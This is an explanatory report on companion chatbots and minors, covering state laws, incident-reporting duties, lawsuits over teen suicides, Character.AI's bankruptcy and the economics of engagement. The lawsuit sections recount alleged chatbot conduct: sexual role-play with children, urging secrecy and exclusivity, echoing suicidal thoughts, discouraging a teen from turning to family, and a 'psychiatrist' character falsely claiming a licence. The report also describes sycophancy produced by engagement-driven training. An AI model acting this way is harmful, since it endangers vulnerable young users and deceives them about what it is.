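# AI companion chatbots and minors: incident reporting duties and engagement-driven design

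## Companion chatbots, engagement and incident reports

A companion chatbot is an AI system that simulates a continuing personal relationship with its user, who may treat it as a friend, a romantic partner, a mentor or a character in a shared story. Nearly three in four American teenagers have tried an AI companion, according to a survey cited in the Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation* (2025). Several families have sued chatbot companies, alleging that the chatbots encouraged their children to harm or kill themselves.

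By June 2026, eleven US states had passed chatbot laws (Eichen and Leong, 2026, *Chatbot laws*). California, one of the eleven, adopted a second, stricter law on 10 September 2026 (Lecher, 2026, *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*). The law is named Adam's Law after Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide in 2025 and whose family alleges that ChatGPT validated his suicidal thoughts. Much of the argument over such laws concerns what a company must report to the authorities when its chatbot fails a young user, and whether a company that wants people to keep talking will cut a conversation short for a child's sake.

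### How the product works

Every companion chatbot runs on a large language model, a neural network that developers train on vast amounts of text to predict the next fragment of text. The model writes its replies one fragment at a time. To turn it into a companion, the operator (the company that makes the chatbot available to users) adds a persona, usually a written description of a name, temperament and history that the model receives with each message. The model retains nothing between conversations, so the operator's software stores past chats, or notes on them, and includes the relevant parts in the model's input. This lets a chatbot ask on Tuesday about an exam the user was dreading on Monday. Many apps also start conversations by sending a phone notification from the character to a user who has not opened the app.

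Replika, Character.AI and Nomi are dedicated companion apps. Their makers openly market personas for friendship, romance, mentoring or therapy, according to *Companion chatbots* (2026), a July analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection of the bill that became Adam's Law. Users can usually shape the character's looks and personality, and some of the apps offer romantic or sexual features.

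ChatGPT and Google's Gemini are general assistants, which their makers market for writing, research and everyday questions. Like companion chatbots, they speak in the first person, use emotional language and recall earlier chats, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has said that ChatGPT can "act like a friend". They differ from companion chatbots far more in marketing and default persona than in the underlying technology. Character.AI announced in October 2025 that it would bar users under 18, so general assistants now matter more to this subject than their advertising suggests.

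### Which products the law covers

The California Legislature's *Companion chatbots* (2025), better known as SB 243, defines a companion chatbot as an AI system with a natural-language interface that gives adaptive, human-like responses and is "capable of meeting a user's social needs", including by showing human-like features and being able to sustain a relationship across several interactions. The statute exempts bots used only for customer service, internal business work or technical assistance. It also exempts video-game characters that cannot discuss anything beyond the game, and simple voice-activated speakers.

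New York's definition, in the New York State Senate's *Section 1700* (2025), is based on how a system is designed. The system must simulate a sustained human-like relationship by doing all of the following: retaining information from earlier sessions to personalise the exchange, asking emotional questions that the user did not prompt, and keeping up a dialogue about personal matters. New York also exempts any system "primarily designed and marketed" for efficiency, research or technical assistance.

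Whether ChatGPT counts as a companion chatbot may depend on the state's definition. In California, its operator can hardly claim that people use it only for technical assistance, and the Assembly committee's July analysis states that general-purpose models can be companion chatbots. In New York, the operator could argue that ChatGPT does not ask unprompted emotional questions, or that the company markets it mainly as a work tool, and either argument would be enough to exclude it. The Future of Privacy Forum expected continuing doubt about how California's definition applies to general-purpose products, since someone must decide when repeated use amounts to a "sustained" relationship. In April 2026, the California Broadband & Video Association opposed another chatbot bill for using California's definition and asked for New York's instead, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and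 Consumer Protection's analysis of that bill, also titled *Companion chatbots* (2026).

A company whose product falls outside the definition of a companion chatbot does not have to file an annual report, publish a protocol or undergo an audit under these laws, however many teenagers confide in the product. The definition of "operator" can also exempt a company. According to the committee's April analysis, SB 243 covers only platforms that offer multiple chatbots. In the enacted text reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026), Adam's Law covers anyone who makes a companion chatbot available to a Californian, but it keeps the older wording for SB 243's annual report. If the committee's reading is correct, a company whose app offers a single companion could have to undergo a child-safety audit but not file an annual report.

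Other legislatures have avoided the problem by using broader definitions. Eichen and Leong report that Colorado, Idaho, Iowa and Nebraska regulate any publicly available AI service that primarily simulates human conversation. New York lawmakers also took a broader approach in June 2026, when they passed the New York State Senate's *S. 9051--B* (2026), a bill on features unsafe for minors. It would cover any generative AI system that gives "ongoing, adaptive responses" in natural language.

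### Three kinds of failure

A chatbot serves sexual content to a minor when it sends sexual text, images or role-play to a user under 18. For example, a 14-year-old asks a character to continue a love story, and the next reply is sexually explicit. Anyone who knows the user's age can establish the failure from a single message.

A grooming pattern is a sequence of messages that builds trust, secrecy and dependence and moves a minor towards sexual interaction. A chatbot character with an adult persona might tell a 13-year-old that nobody else understands her, ask her some days later to keep the chats from her parents, and then turn the conversation romantic. Most of these messages would look harmless or merely odd to a moderator who read them one at a time. The term applies to the messages regardless of whether the language model intends anything by them.

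In December 2025, attorneys general from 42 states wrote to the main chatbot companies about such conversations. Their letter, which the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection quotes at length, lists parents' reports that chatbots with adult personas pursued romances with children and told them to hide the relationship. No court has tested these accounts in the form the letter gives them. Adam's Law requires reasonable measures against three separate kinds of output: simulated romantic interest, claims of a special relationship with the child, and instructions to conceal use.

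A failure to refer occurs when a conversation warrants a crisis referral and the chatbot gives none or gives it too late. A crisis referral is a message that directs the user to a suicide hotline, text line or other crisis service. For example, a 16-year-old writes on several evenings that he does not want to be alive, and the chatbot answers kindly and continues the conversation. A filter that scans the chatbot's replies for forbidden content would find nothing, because the failure is an omission. A person or a detector has to judge from the user's messages that a referral was due.

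### Four ways for a regulator to find out

A single event triggers an incident report, which the operator must send to an authority by a deadline. The report can show a regulator, soon after the event, what the user wrote, how the chatbot replied, what age the company had on file and which version of the model was running. If the fault is still affecting other users, the regulator can act before it spreads. But the operator can only report events it notices. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection said in April that OpenAI relies on automated detection, user reports and human review of flagged content. A conversation that all of these miss would produce no report.

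California's and New York's companion-chatbot laws do not require operators to file incident reports. New York's article, which AGORA's *New York Senate Bill S3008C ("Part U, AI companion models")* (2025) reproduces in full, contains no reporting duty. *A Victory for Children*, a press release from the office of Senator Steve Padilla, who wrote California's Adam's Law, lists an "incident reporting mechanism" among the law's requirements. But in the text at GovBuddy, outsiders report to the operator, and consumers may complain to the attorney general. An operator that knows a child has died or seriously self-harmed because of its chatbot's conversations must notify a parent where practicable and preserve the records for at least three years, but the act does not require it to tell the state.

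A periodic report gives totals and describes procedures at fixed intervals. SB 243 will require one every year from July 2027, including the number of crisis referrals the operator issued. Totals show scale and trends, which no single case can, and let a regulator compare companies, but they are poor at showing failure. If two operators each issued 10,000 referrals in a year, they would report the same number even if one had missed 500 conversations that warranted a referral and the other had missed 10,000.

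California's report also will not show how many referrals went to minors, because it is limited to the items the statute lists, and users' ages are not among them. The Future of Privacy Forum noted that the statute requires "evidence-based" methods but defines neither that term nor "suicidal ideation," so two companies may not be counting the same thing.

A published safety protocol describes how an operator's chatbot should detect and handle problems such as suicidal messages. Unlike an incident report, it is available before anything has gone wrong, and it gives parents, courts and regulators a commitment against which to judge the company's conduct. It does not show whether the system works as described.

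To learn whether a company follows its own policies, a regulator needs an independent audit by an outside examiner with access to internal records. An audit could reveal that engineers never switched on a safeguard the company describes on its website. Adam's Law requires the first audits by January 2029 for products already on the market, and then every two years. It exempts operators with less than $500 million in yearly revenue until 2032. The public will see only a high-level summary. Because audits are two years apart, auditors will also learn late about a fault introduced by a software update, unless the operator's own risk assessment flagged the update as an increased danger to children.

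### Engagement optimisation

Engagement optimisation means designing or training a product to increase how long people use it, how many messages they send or how often they return. A common measure is retention, the share of users who come back after a set time. Some methods are ordinary product design, such as notifications in the character's voice or a persona that protests when the user says goodbye. Others can be part of training. Developers ask people to judge a model's replies, then adjust the model to produce more of the kind those people prefer. People tend to prefer agreement, so this can produce sycophancy, a habit of flattering users and endorsing what they already think, even if nobody planned it. A company that scored replies by whether the user wrote back, or opened the app the next day, would be training the model to keep people talking. The replies people prefer may often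 be the ones that keep them talking. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection cites a 2026 study in *Science* by Cheng and colleagues, which found that AI answers endorsed deceptive, harmful or illegal conduct 49 per cent more often than human answers did, and that users of sycophantic AI came to trust it more and wanted to use it more.

High engagement is not in itself harmful. A count of return visits does not distinguish a teenager who comes back because the chats help from one who cannot stop, and the Future of Privacy Forum mentions a Stanford study in which 3 per cent of young adults using a companion chatbot credited it with temporarily halting suicidal thoughts. The problem arises when increasing engagement conflicts with the user's interest. A crisis referral sends the user to somebody else, a reminder to take a break may end the session, and a refusal to play a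 romantic part disappoints the user, so each is likely to reduce the number of messages. This conflict has been difficult to address in law. The version of Adam's Law that the Assembly committee examined in July defined "sycophantic" as validating a user's wishes "for the primary purpose or effect of optimizing engagement", so a regulator would have had to prove something about the company's aims or its metrics. The enacted text instead refers to excessive praise or flattery "disproportionate to the context", which a regulator can judge from the transcript.

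### Why a user's age matters

One developmental concern is that a companion that never tires, objects or asks for anything in return may teach young people the wrong lessons about other people. In a 2026 paper quoted by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, Fraser and colleagues warn of unrealistic expectations among younger users who are "still developing relational capacities". The concern is reasoned, but the effect has not yet been measured. Minnesota's attorney general likewise writes that long-term harms such as "social deskilling" "may arise". Adam's Law nevertheless addresses the concern, with protections that vary by age. Parents must be able to shut off access for a child under 16, while users aged 16 and 17 may have a chatbot that remembers them if the operator adds effective guardrails.

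A user's age determines which legal duties apply. SB 243 originally attached its protections for minors to any user whom the operator "knows is a minor". Under this actual-knowledge standard, the duty begins once the company has the information, for instance because the user entered a birth date. As the Future of Privacy Forum pointed out, what an operator knows may depend on what it collects, so the standard favours companies that do not ask users their age. The alternative is to require age assurance, in which operators establish or estimate age by methods ranging from checking identity documents to predicting age from behaviour.

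In California, Adam's Law now deletes the duties that depended on an operator knowing that a user was a minor. It requires operators either to determine a user's age, chiefly from an age-bracket signal supplied by the phone's operating system or app store, or to give every user the protections due to a child. The New York State Senate bill keeps "actual knowledge" in its definition of a minor but removes the advantage of not knowing a user's age, because an operator could offer the features that the bill classes as unsafe only after an accepted age check had shown that the user was not a minor. A user's own statement that they are an adult would not count as a check.

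The choice of standard also changes what a company would have to report. Under actual knowledge, a sexual exchange with a 15-year-old who entered a false birth date would not count as an incident involving a minor. Under estimation, it would count if the system correctly identified the user as a minor, but the company would also report exchanges with adults whom the system mistook for minors.

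## What lawsuits and court files show

California and New York don't require operators to report individual failures, so much of what outsiders know about particular conversations comes from lawsuits. Bereaved parents can attach a child's chats to a complaint, and a state that sues can draw on a company's internal records. These documents reproduce long exchanges that surveys and annual totals would miss, but almost everything in them is an allegation by one side.

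### Sewell Setzer III and Juliana Peralta

Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, died by suicide in February 2024 after months of conversations with characters on Character.AI. That October his mother, Megan Garcia, brought the first wrongful-death suit against the app's maker, Character Technologies. The Kentucky Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026), filed to begin a separate suit by the state, recounts her allegations and reproduces parts of the chats.

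A month or two after Sewell started using the app, his parents noticed him spending more time alone in his bedroom. He began to have trouble at school and was diagnosed with anxiety and a disruptive mood disorder. Characters based on *Game of Thrones* had sexual conversations with him, and one encouraged him to engage only with it. When he voiced suicidal thoughts, the chatbot echoed them. He wrote in his journal that he could not go a day without the character and felt he had fallen in love with it. According to the police report, the last thing he did was message the character.

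According to Garcia, the chats contained sexual content, pressure towards exclusivity and a missed crisis within the same few months. A regulator that treated these as separate failures might receive three reports about one boy. If the operator noticed only the sexual messages, the regulator might receive one report that left out the suicidal messages.

Character Technologies announced new safeguards on the day Garcia sued. Certain phrases about suicide or self-harm would trigger a message directing the user to a national lifeline, and the app would notify users after an hour on it. The company also said it had changed its models for minors to make suggestive material less likely. In court, it argued that the First Amendment protected its chatbots' output. In May 2025, the judge refused to dismiss most of the claims and was not prepared, at that stage, to treat the output as speech.

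Juliana Peralta, a 13-year-old in Colorado, died by suicide on 8 November 2023, nearly four months before Sewell. Her parents sued in September 2025, in the same week as two other families, according to Bloomberg Law's *Character.AI, Google Sued Again Over Chatbot Harm to Children* (2025). According to the Kentucky Attorney General's account of their complaint, she was closest to "Hero", a character from a video game, which told her how much it loved her. Other characters had sexual conversations with her, and one described violent acts. She drew away from her friends and family. Around October 2023, she told Hero she was planning to write a suicide letter.

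Kentucky also cites a December 2025 report by the CBS programme *60 Minutes*. The programme reported that Juliana wrote 55 times that she intended to kill herself, and that the app never alerted her parents or got her any help. The company declined to be interviewed but told the programme in a statement that it had "always prioritized safety for all users".

In January 2026 Character Technologies and Google, a co-defendant that had licensed Character's technology, agreed to settle Garcia's suit and suits by families in Colorado, New York and Texas. They did not disclose the terms. Jones (2026), in *Character.AI’s December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids’ Data*, dates the final settlement and dismissal of Garcia's case to October 2026. Her case will therefore not go to trial, where the company's staff might have testified about what they saw, and experts about whether the chats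 contributed to Sewell's death.

### Adam Raine

Adam Raine, the teenager for whom California named Adam's Law, died by suicide in April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT. His parents say the chatbot guided him to that decision, according to CBS News' *California family pushes for AI chatbot protections after son's death*. Their suit, filed in San Francisco in August 2025, alleges that he first used ChatGPT for schoolwork, then came to confide in it, and that its replies discouraged him from turning to his family. It also alleges that OpenAI's moderation system flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm content, 23 of them with more than 90 per cent confidence, and that the conversations still continued.

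OpenAI responded in November 2025 that ChatGPT had not caused his death. It said the chatbot had urged him more than 100 times to seek help, and that he had violated its terms of use by bypassing its safety measures. Both sides' counts could be right. If they are, the case shows another weakness in California's future annual count of crisis referrals. A boy who kept returning in distress and received repeated referrals would raise the company's total. A rule based on repeated high-confidence flags for one user would have identified him.

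### The suits by Kentucky and Pennsylvania

Kentucky sued Character Technologies and its founders, Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, on 8 January 2026. It was the first chatbot harm case by any state, according to Bloomberg Law's *Character.AI Hit With First State Kids’ Chatbot Harm Suit* (2026). The main claim, under the state's consumer-protection law, depends on whether the company's practices were unfair or misleading, so Kentucky need not prove that a chatbot caused a particular death. The state is seeking an injunction and civil penalties of up to $2,000 for each wilful violation.

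Much of the complaint concerns what the founders knew before they launched the app in September 2022. Both had worked at Google on LaMDA, a conversational model. Kentucky alleges that Google held LaMDA back because of unresolved safety concerns. In a 2023 interview, Shazeer said that large companies worried about products that "can say anything", and that his own plan was to build one and "launch as fast as we can".

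These quotations are decent evidence that the founders understood such a model could produce harmful text. They do not show that anyone at the company knew what a character was writing to Juliana Peralta in October 2023, which the company would have needed to know to report an incident.

The complaint comes closer to showing that kind of knowledge in its account of reports sent to the company. In March 2025 a user reported something to the help centre and got an automated reply promising to look into it, and in June a minor sent in a complaint. Redactions in the public copy hide what each of them reported, along with most of the other chat extracts and the company's usage figures. The public therefore cannot yet tell whether the company had specific warnings, though a judge may eventually be able to.

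Character Technologies responded to criticism mainly by changing the product. In December 2024 it said it would limit minors to characters that its safety team had reviewed. In March 2025 it began offering parents a summary of how long their child spent on the app and with which characters, but not the content of the conversations. Kentucky considers these measures ineffective. It alleges that children could avoid the summary by changing the email address on the account, and that even after the company removed open-ended chat for minors, they could still use it by entering a false birth date.

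No other attorney general had sued the company by mid-October 2026, according to Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026), a news report on a notice that a coalition of states filed in the bankruptcy court. Several of the states had started investigating after Garcia's suit and had tried unsuccessfully to negotiate safety terms with the company.

Pennsylvania's case came from its medical board and rests on a conversation started by a state investigator. According to the Pennsylvania Department of State's *Petition for Review in the Nature of a Complaint in Equity* (2026), the investigator opened a free account, searched for "psychiatry" and chose a character named Emilie, which the site presented as a doctor of psychiatry. He wrote that he felt sad, empty and tired all the time. The chatbot mentioned depression and offered to book an assessment. When he asked whether it was licensed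 in Pennsylvania, it said yes and gave an invalid licence number. Users had interacted with the character about 45,500 times by mid-April 2026.

The petition does not mention any minor or injured user. It does not need to, because the state asks only for an order to stop unlicensed practice, and Pennsylvania's Medical Practice Act lets a court issue one without proof of harm, so the transcript alone could be enough to decide the case.

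According to the Kentucky Attorney General, Character Technologies chose in December 2024 to strengthen the disclaimers on characters with titles such as "therapist" or "doctor" instead of banning those characters. Sixteen months later, one of these characters was offering an assessment for depression. Teenagers who believe a psychiatrist is already treating them have less reason to look for a real one.

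### What a bankrupt operator's files contain

Character Technologies filed for bankruptcy in Delaware on 12 October 2026 and proposed to sell all or nearly all its assets, according to its *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026). The proposed sale drew public attention to what records a companion-chatbot company keeps, which companion-chatbot laws had not brought to light.

According to Bot Mutiny's summary, the states' notice lists account details, the text of conversations and audio calls, behavioural data, device identifiers and subscribers' payment information. The Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Challenges Plan to Auction Off Character.AI Users’ Private Chats* (2026) adds that the records link each chat to the user's profile and IP address, and include risk scores for users the company had flagged. Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Chat Sale* (2026) points out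 that these are the attorneys general's descriptions, not findings by a court.

The states say there were more than 21.6 million American accounts by March 2025. More than 2.1 million of them, about one in ten, had a declared age under 18. The number of children could be lower than 2.1 million, because one child can open several accounts. It could also be higher. The states argue that many minors are probably recorded as adults because the company did not adequately verify ages between 2022 and 2025.

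If the description is accurate, the company already held most of what an incident report would contain: both sides of the conversation, the age on file and a sign that its own systems had flagged the user. An operator in this position could hardly object that reporting would require it to collect new data. Its main extra cost would be paying people to review the flagged conversations.

The risk scores could also show what the company knew and when. A high score from before a user's death would mean that the company's systems had detected some danger, but the score might not legally count as knowledge if no employee had looked at it. The states have not publicly explained when the company began scoring users or what the scores measured. If the scores were designed to find people who evade a sexual-content filter, they would reveal little about suicide risk.

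The Illinois Attorney General also alleges that Character Technologies gave bidders information about its safety failures and legal exposure that the court did not have. The bidders had a financial reason to ask for it.

### The fight over selling the chats

The states first set conditions for any buyer, including age checks that did not rely on a self-reported birth date, crisis safeguards, an end to characters posing as doctors or therapists, and a chance for every user to delete their data before a sale. Judge Brendan Shannon indicated on 30 October that he would overrule objections to the auction rules. The standard contract the company then offered bidders contained none of the states' nine conditions, according to *Character.ai sale contract omits 40 attorneys general's user data conditions* (Rijo, 2026).

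The attorneys general quoted the privacy policy's assurance that the company did not sell personal information. The company maintained that the policy allowed it to transfer user data in a sale, according to *Character.AI's bankruptcy sale and the handling of user chats* (2026). The difference matters because the privacy safeguard in bankruptcy law that the states invoked applies only where a company has promised not to transfer its users' data, as Bot Mutiny explains. Shannon at first only encouraged the company to consider a consumer privacy ombudsman, an independent adviser to the court on what data a company may sell and on what terms. He later ordered the appointment, and Lucy Thomson took up the post on 18 November.

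By then the company had an opening bidder for the app and its data. Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC offered $10 million in cash one day after it was incorporated, and the company asked the court to keep the name of its financial backer confidential. Hong (2026), in *Character.AI will auction chats from 2.1 million minors' accounts Tuesday*, reported that the proposed agreement put no limits on how the buyer could use the data or pass it on. Forty-two attorneys general asked the court to reject the terms, or at least to exclude children's conversations.

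In the most recent ruling, which favored the company, Shannon approved Smirks and Pangs as lead bidder after its backer was identified as Octave Advisors, a New York investment firm, according to Giella's *List of States Sounding Alarm on AI Company Selling Kids' Data*. The ombudsman and the Justice Department's bankruptcy watchdog had objected to the bidder but withdrew their objections after the disclosure.

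Smirks and Pangs won the auction in December with a bid worth more than $32 million. The cash portion was $24.7 million, according to The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026). Disney won a $20 million licence to some of Character.ai's technology, excluding the app and the chats. In *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026), Character.ai said that user information would pass to the new owner so that people could keep their accounts and chat histories, but that accounts of users under 18 and their associated data would not be transferred. The sale still needs Shannon's approval, and the hearing is due on 7 and 8 December.

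The exclusion is a real concession, but it will not cover a child who signed up with an adult's birth date. It also may not cover someone who confided in a chatbot at 15 in 2023 and is now an adult. The states' objection, by contrast, expressly covers chats that users created as minors.

The sale also includes the company's AI models, and Jones argues that deleting a child's conversations would not remove what a model had already learned from them. Jones cites a 2022 Federal Trade Commission order that made WW International and its subsidiary Kurbo destroy models built with the personal data of children under 13. Shannon could order something similar, though a buyer would then presumably pay less.

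The company did not explain in its announcement what will happen to the minors' records that remain. Deleting them would protect the children's privacy, but it would also destroy investigators' best evidence of how often the chatbots failed those children.

### What cases can establish

On this subject, only lawsuits can produce both full chat logs, which are the best evidence for a grooming pattern, and interviews, emails and scores that show what a company knew and when.

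Families sue after something terrible has happened, so court files don't include crisis referrals that worked or lonely teenagers who talked to a chatbot for a year and then outgrew it. Two deaths among the users of an app with more than 20 million people a month are not enough to establish a failure rate, or to show whether its young users were at greater risk than similar teenagers who never used it.

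Lawyers also choose the extracts, which can leave out a referral that came ten messages later, just as OpenAI's figure of more than 100 leaves out whatever ChatGPT wrote in between. Much of what appears in several sets of legal papers goes back to the same few transcripts, so repetition isn't necessarily corroboration. Kentucky's account of Sewell's chats cites Garcia's complaint at nearly every step, and the state's figure of 55 suicidal messages from Juliana comes from television.

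Causation is even harder to establish. Sewell's parents saw him decline a month or two after he began using the app. The chatbot may have made a healthy boy ill, or he may have already been becoming ill, sought out a companion that was always available and got worse while using it. Medical records and expert witnesses might have helped a jury decide between these explanations, but the case settled first.

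A duty to report incidents does not have to wait until the cause of a child's distress is known. For example, records show whether a 13-year-old received a crisis referral after she wrote about suicide.

### Which message would have triggered a report?

Suppose that in autumn 2023 the law had required Character Technologies to report all three kinds of failure to a state authority, and that Juliana Peralta's chats went as her family and Kentucky describe them.

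The first sexually explicit reply she received would have been reportable on its own if the company had her age on file as 13. At the time, the app relied entirely on the birth date a user entered. If she had entered an adult's birth date, a duty that depended on actual knowledge that a user was a minor would never have applied.

Hero's declarations of love would not have triggered anything by themselves. A reviewer would have had to connect them with the sexual messages from other characters. Software that checked each character's chat separately would have found an affectionate friend in one chat and explicit role-play in another. The operator would have had to examine everything the account received to detect a grooming pattern.

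Her suicidal messages are the clearest trigger for a report, but there were 55 of them by *60 Minutes*' count. Requiring a report for every mention would have produced 55 reports about one girl, while waiting for an explicit plan might have produced only one, in October, when she wrote of the suicide letter. It would be more sensible to require a report at the first mention that drew no crisis referral and have the operator add later mentions to the same file. The report would then have come earlier, perhaps at the first of the 55 messages.

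Software could easily have found the October message, since it mentioned suicide outright, but judging whether Juliana was at risk would have been harder. She was writing under an invented name to a character from a game, and an app for shared fiction probably hosts far more suicidal characters than suicidal users. A reviewer could have dismissed the message as part of a story. But missing a real risk of suicide would be much worse than showing a lifeline number to a girl who was only telling a story, which would do little more than interrupt it.

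Kentucky dates the message to "in or around October 2023". If she sent it that month, she did so between eight and 38 days before she died, so a report due within three days would have arrived while she was alive, but one due within 30 days might not have. Even a prompt report would have gone only to an official. A crisis referral or a call to her family had a better chance of helping her.

The report might have done more to help Sewell Setzer, who died nearly four months after Juliana. If a regulator had learned in November 2023 that the app had given no referral to a suicidal child, it could have asked whether the app gave referrals to anyone. Character Technologies announced its lifeline message in October 2024, on the day Sewell's mother sued.

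A reporting duty triggered by a user's death would have worked far more slowly. Unless someone had told the company earlier, it would have learned of Juliana's death from her parents' lawsuit, 22 months later.

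## What company finances and internal documents show about engagement

In a suit against Character Technologies, the Kentucky Attorney General alleges that the company designed its characters to entice children "in a manner that prioritizes engagement over child wellbeing". Company accounts and internal documents are better evidence for or against that charge than chat logs, since a chatbot's replies don't show what the company hoped to gain from them. Character Technologies' bankruptcy put its costs and revenue on the court record in October 2026, and in 2025 journalists obtained two sets of guidelines for Meta's chatbots.

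### How a companion app makes money from a user

A subscription brings in the same fee every month however much the subscriber chats. Advertising and in-app purchases bring in money while the user is on the app. The main cost of serving a user is computing, because the language model has to run on expensive chips for every reply. For one user in one month, then:

Profit = (subscription fee × chance that the user stays) + minutes × (advertising and purchases per minute − computing cost per minute)

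Suppose a subscriber pays $10 a month and sees no ads, and each minute of chat costs the company a tenth of a cent in computing. An hour of chat a day costs the company $1.80 a month, and two hours a day costs $3.60. Since the fee is the same either way, the company would prefer shorter chats if it could be sure the subscriber would renew.

Renewals are worth a lot to a company that charges a flat subscription. If 80 per cent of subscribers renew each month, the average subscriber pays five times, and at 90 per cent, ten times. A company that raised its renewal rate from 80 to 90 per cent by getting people to chat for two hours a day instead of one would earn $64 from each subscriber after computing costs, up from $41. The second hour would add nothing to the monthly fee, but the extra renewals would more than cover its cost. The ideal customer under a flat subscription feels strongly attached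 to the chatbot but talks to it for only ten minutes a day.

Advertising can make free users' time profitable. If a free user brings in 0.15 cents a minute from advertisements and purchases, and computing costs 0.1 cents, the company makes 0.05 cents a minute and has a reason to keep the user chatting as long as possible. If the user brings in only 0.05 cents, the company loses money on every minute. But if computing costs fall below 0.05 cents a minute, longer use becomes profitable even if advertising revenue per minute stays the same.

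By the same arithmetic, a crisis referral that ended a chat 40 minutes early would cost the advertising-funded app two cents and save the subscription app four cents. If the user then cancelled, the company would lose only one customer. But if making the chatbot less flattering to everyone lowered the renewal rate from 90 to 80 per cent, it would halve what the average subscriber pays in total. A company that thought only about money would therefore have little reason to resist hotline messages and a strong reason to resist changes to the chatbot's everyday personality.

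### Character.AI's costs and revenue

Colin Adams, chief executive of Character Technologies, described the company's finances in a declaration to the bankruptcy court. *Character.ai's Bankruptcy Documents Show the Economics of AI Don't Work* (Koebler, 2026), published by the news site 404 Media, covers the declaration. *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) summarises that article's figures.

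Character.AI spent $13.8 million a month on computing in 2024, $10 million a month in 2025, and about $7 million a month in the first eight months of 2026, when the total was $56.1 million. Subscriptions never brought in more than $2.8 million a month and sometimes brought in less than $1 million. The company added advertising in mid-2025 and in-app purchases in early 2026, and its revenue from all sources peaked at $5.3 million a month. PYMNTS's *Character.ai Bankruptcy Exposes the High Cost of AI Companionship* (2026) describes monthly revenue as having "exceeded" that figure, so the true peak may be somewhat higher.

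Karandeep Anand, then chief executive, said the app had about 20 million monthly users in late 2025 (*After teen death lawsuits, Character.AI will restrict chats for under-18 users*). Dividing each total by 20 million gives a rough figure per user.

| Item | Monthly total | Per monthly user |
|---|---|---|
| Computing, 2024 | $13.8 million | 69 cents |
| Computing, 2025 | $10 million | 50 cents |
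| Computing, January to August 2026 | $7 million | 35 cents |
| Salaries and benefits, January to August 2026 | $2.5 million | 12 cents |
| Subscriptions, best month | $2.8 million | 14 cents |
| All revenue, best month | $5.3 million | 27 cents |

These are very rough averages. The number of users surely changed between 2024 and 2026, and if it was 25 million in 2024, computing cost 55 cents per user that year instead of 69. The averages also count somebody who opened the app once the same as somebody who chatted for hours every night. The computing bill probably includes training, which doesn't grow with each conversation. Adams said the company had stopped developing its own foundation models and now adapted open-weight models, which anyone can download. Part of the fall in costs may therefore have come from less training.

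Even so, computing alone cost more per user in the cheapest of the three periods (35 cents) than the company took in per user in its best month (about 27 cents).

Very few users paid for a subscription. The main plan cost $9.99 a month, according to Sacra's *Character.AI*, a profile by an investment-research firm. At that price, $2.8 million a month would come from about 280,000 subscribers, or 1.4 per cent of 20 million users. If every subscriber paid about $8, the starting price in some reports, the share would be 1.75 per cent. Each $9.99 subscription would have covered the average computing costs of 20 users in 2025, but there were at least 50 users for every subscriber.

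Until advertising began, the roughly 98 per cent of users who did not subscribe brought in almost no revenue, and every minute they spent chatting added to the company's computing costs. The subscription's benefits included priority access at busy times and faster replies, so the company was rationing computing among its free users while trying to persuade some of them to subscribe.

A company might still want free users to chat for hours. Some would eventually subscribe, and many created characters that attracted other people. A large and devoted audience may also have impressed investors, a motive the profit formula leaves out. They valued the company at $1 billion in 2023, when it had little revenue. In 2024 Google agreed to license the company's technology and rehire its founders, in a deal that The Information's *Before Google's $2.7 Billion Deal With AI Startup, a Stark Warning* valued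 at $2.7 billion. At $5.3 million a month, users would have needed more than 42 years to pay that much. The deal shows that the founders and investors could do well from a product that lost money on its users, though the price doesn't measure what engagement was worth, because Google was paying for technology and people.

Advertising and purchases supplied at least $2.5 million of Character.AI's $5.3 million revenue in its best month, since subscriptions never exceeded $2.8 million a month. That is a substantial sum for such new products, but only about a third of the average monthly computing bill in 2026. Averaged over all its users, the company was probably still losing money on the time they spent.

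An additional minute of chat may still have been profitable. A company that has already rented its chips for the month pays little more when somebody chats at a quiet hour, and it can still show that person an advertisement. Checking this would require the number of minutes, the advertising revenue they produced and the cost of serving a few more. Kentucky's complaint contains usage figures, but they are redacted in the public copy.

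Adams said the company had moved its chatbots to cheaper chips, which lowers the cost of each minute of use, while advertisements and purchases raised the income from it. The app's next owner will therefore have much more reason to want long conversations than the company had in 2024.

Character.AI is also only one company. According to PYMNTS, companion apps together took in $150 million on mobile devices between January and March 2026, over 12 times their total for the same months of 2023. That averages $50 million a month, roughly nine times Character.AI's revenue from all sources in its best month. Other companies have evidently found it easier to charge for companionship, though revenue alone doesn't show whether they make a profit.

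### What the company gave up by removing minors from chat

Tom Jones reported in *Teens are upset that they can't speak to Character.AI chatbots anymore* that, after announcing its ban in late October 2025, Character.AI limited users under 18 to two hours of open-ended chat a day, then began cutting off their access in November. The company planned to offer them videos, stories and streams with its characters instead. Anand called the change "a very bold step" and said that chatbots were not the right entertainment for teenagers.

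The company expected some teenagers to be upset about losing access to its chatbots. Newser's *Teens Are Mourning Their AI Chatbots* reports that it consulted teenagers through a nonprofit, ConnectSafely, gave users time to download their chats and apologised in a letter. Mental-health professionals warned that a sudden cut-off could distress users who had become dependent, and the company brought in two outside services, Koko and ThroughLine, to help users at risk find support. These precautions are decent evidence that the company knew some teenagers were strongly attached to its characters, but they don't show how many were or whether the attachment had harmed them.

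The change may have cost the company very little, and may even have saved it money. Anand said that less than 10 per cent of users declared themselves to be under 18, which would be fewer than two million people. If each cost as much to serve as the average user in 2025, removing all of them would have saved up to $1 million a month in computing. If each also brought in the average revenue per user from the company's best month, the company would have lost about $530,000 a month in revenue.

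Teenagers were probably not average users, though. They may have chatted more than adults, which would increase the saving, and they generally have less money to spend. But a 16-year-old who loves the app might subscribe at 18, and losing such users would reduce revenue for years. Some minors may also have stayed by opening new accounts with false birth dates, so the company would have neither saved nor lost money on them.

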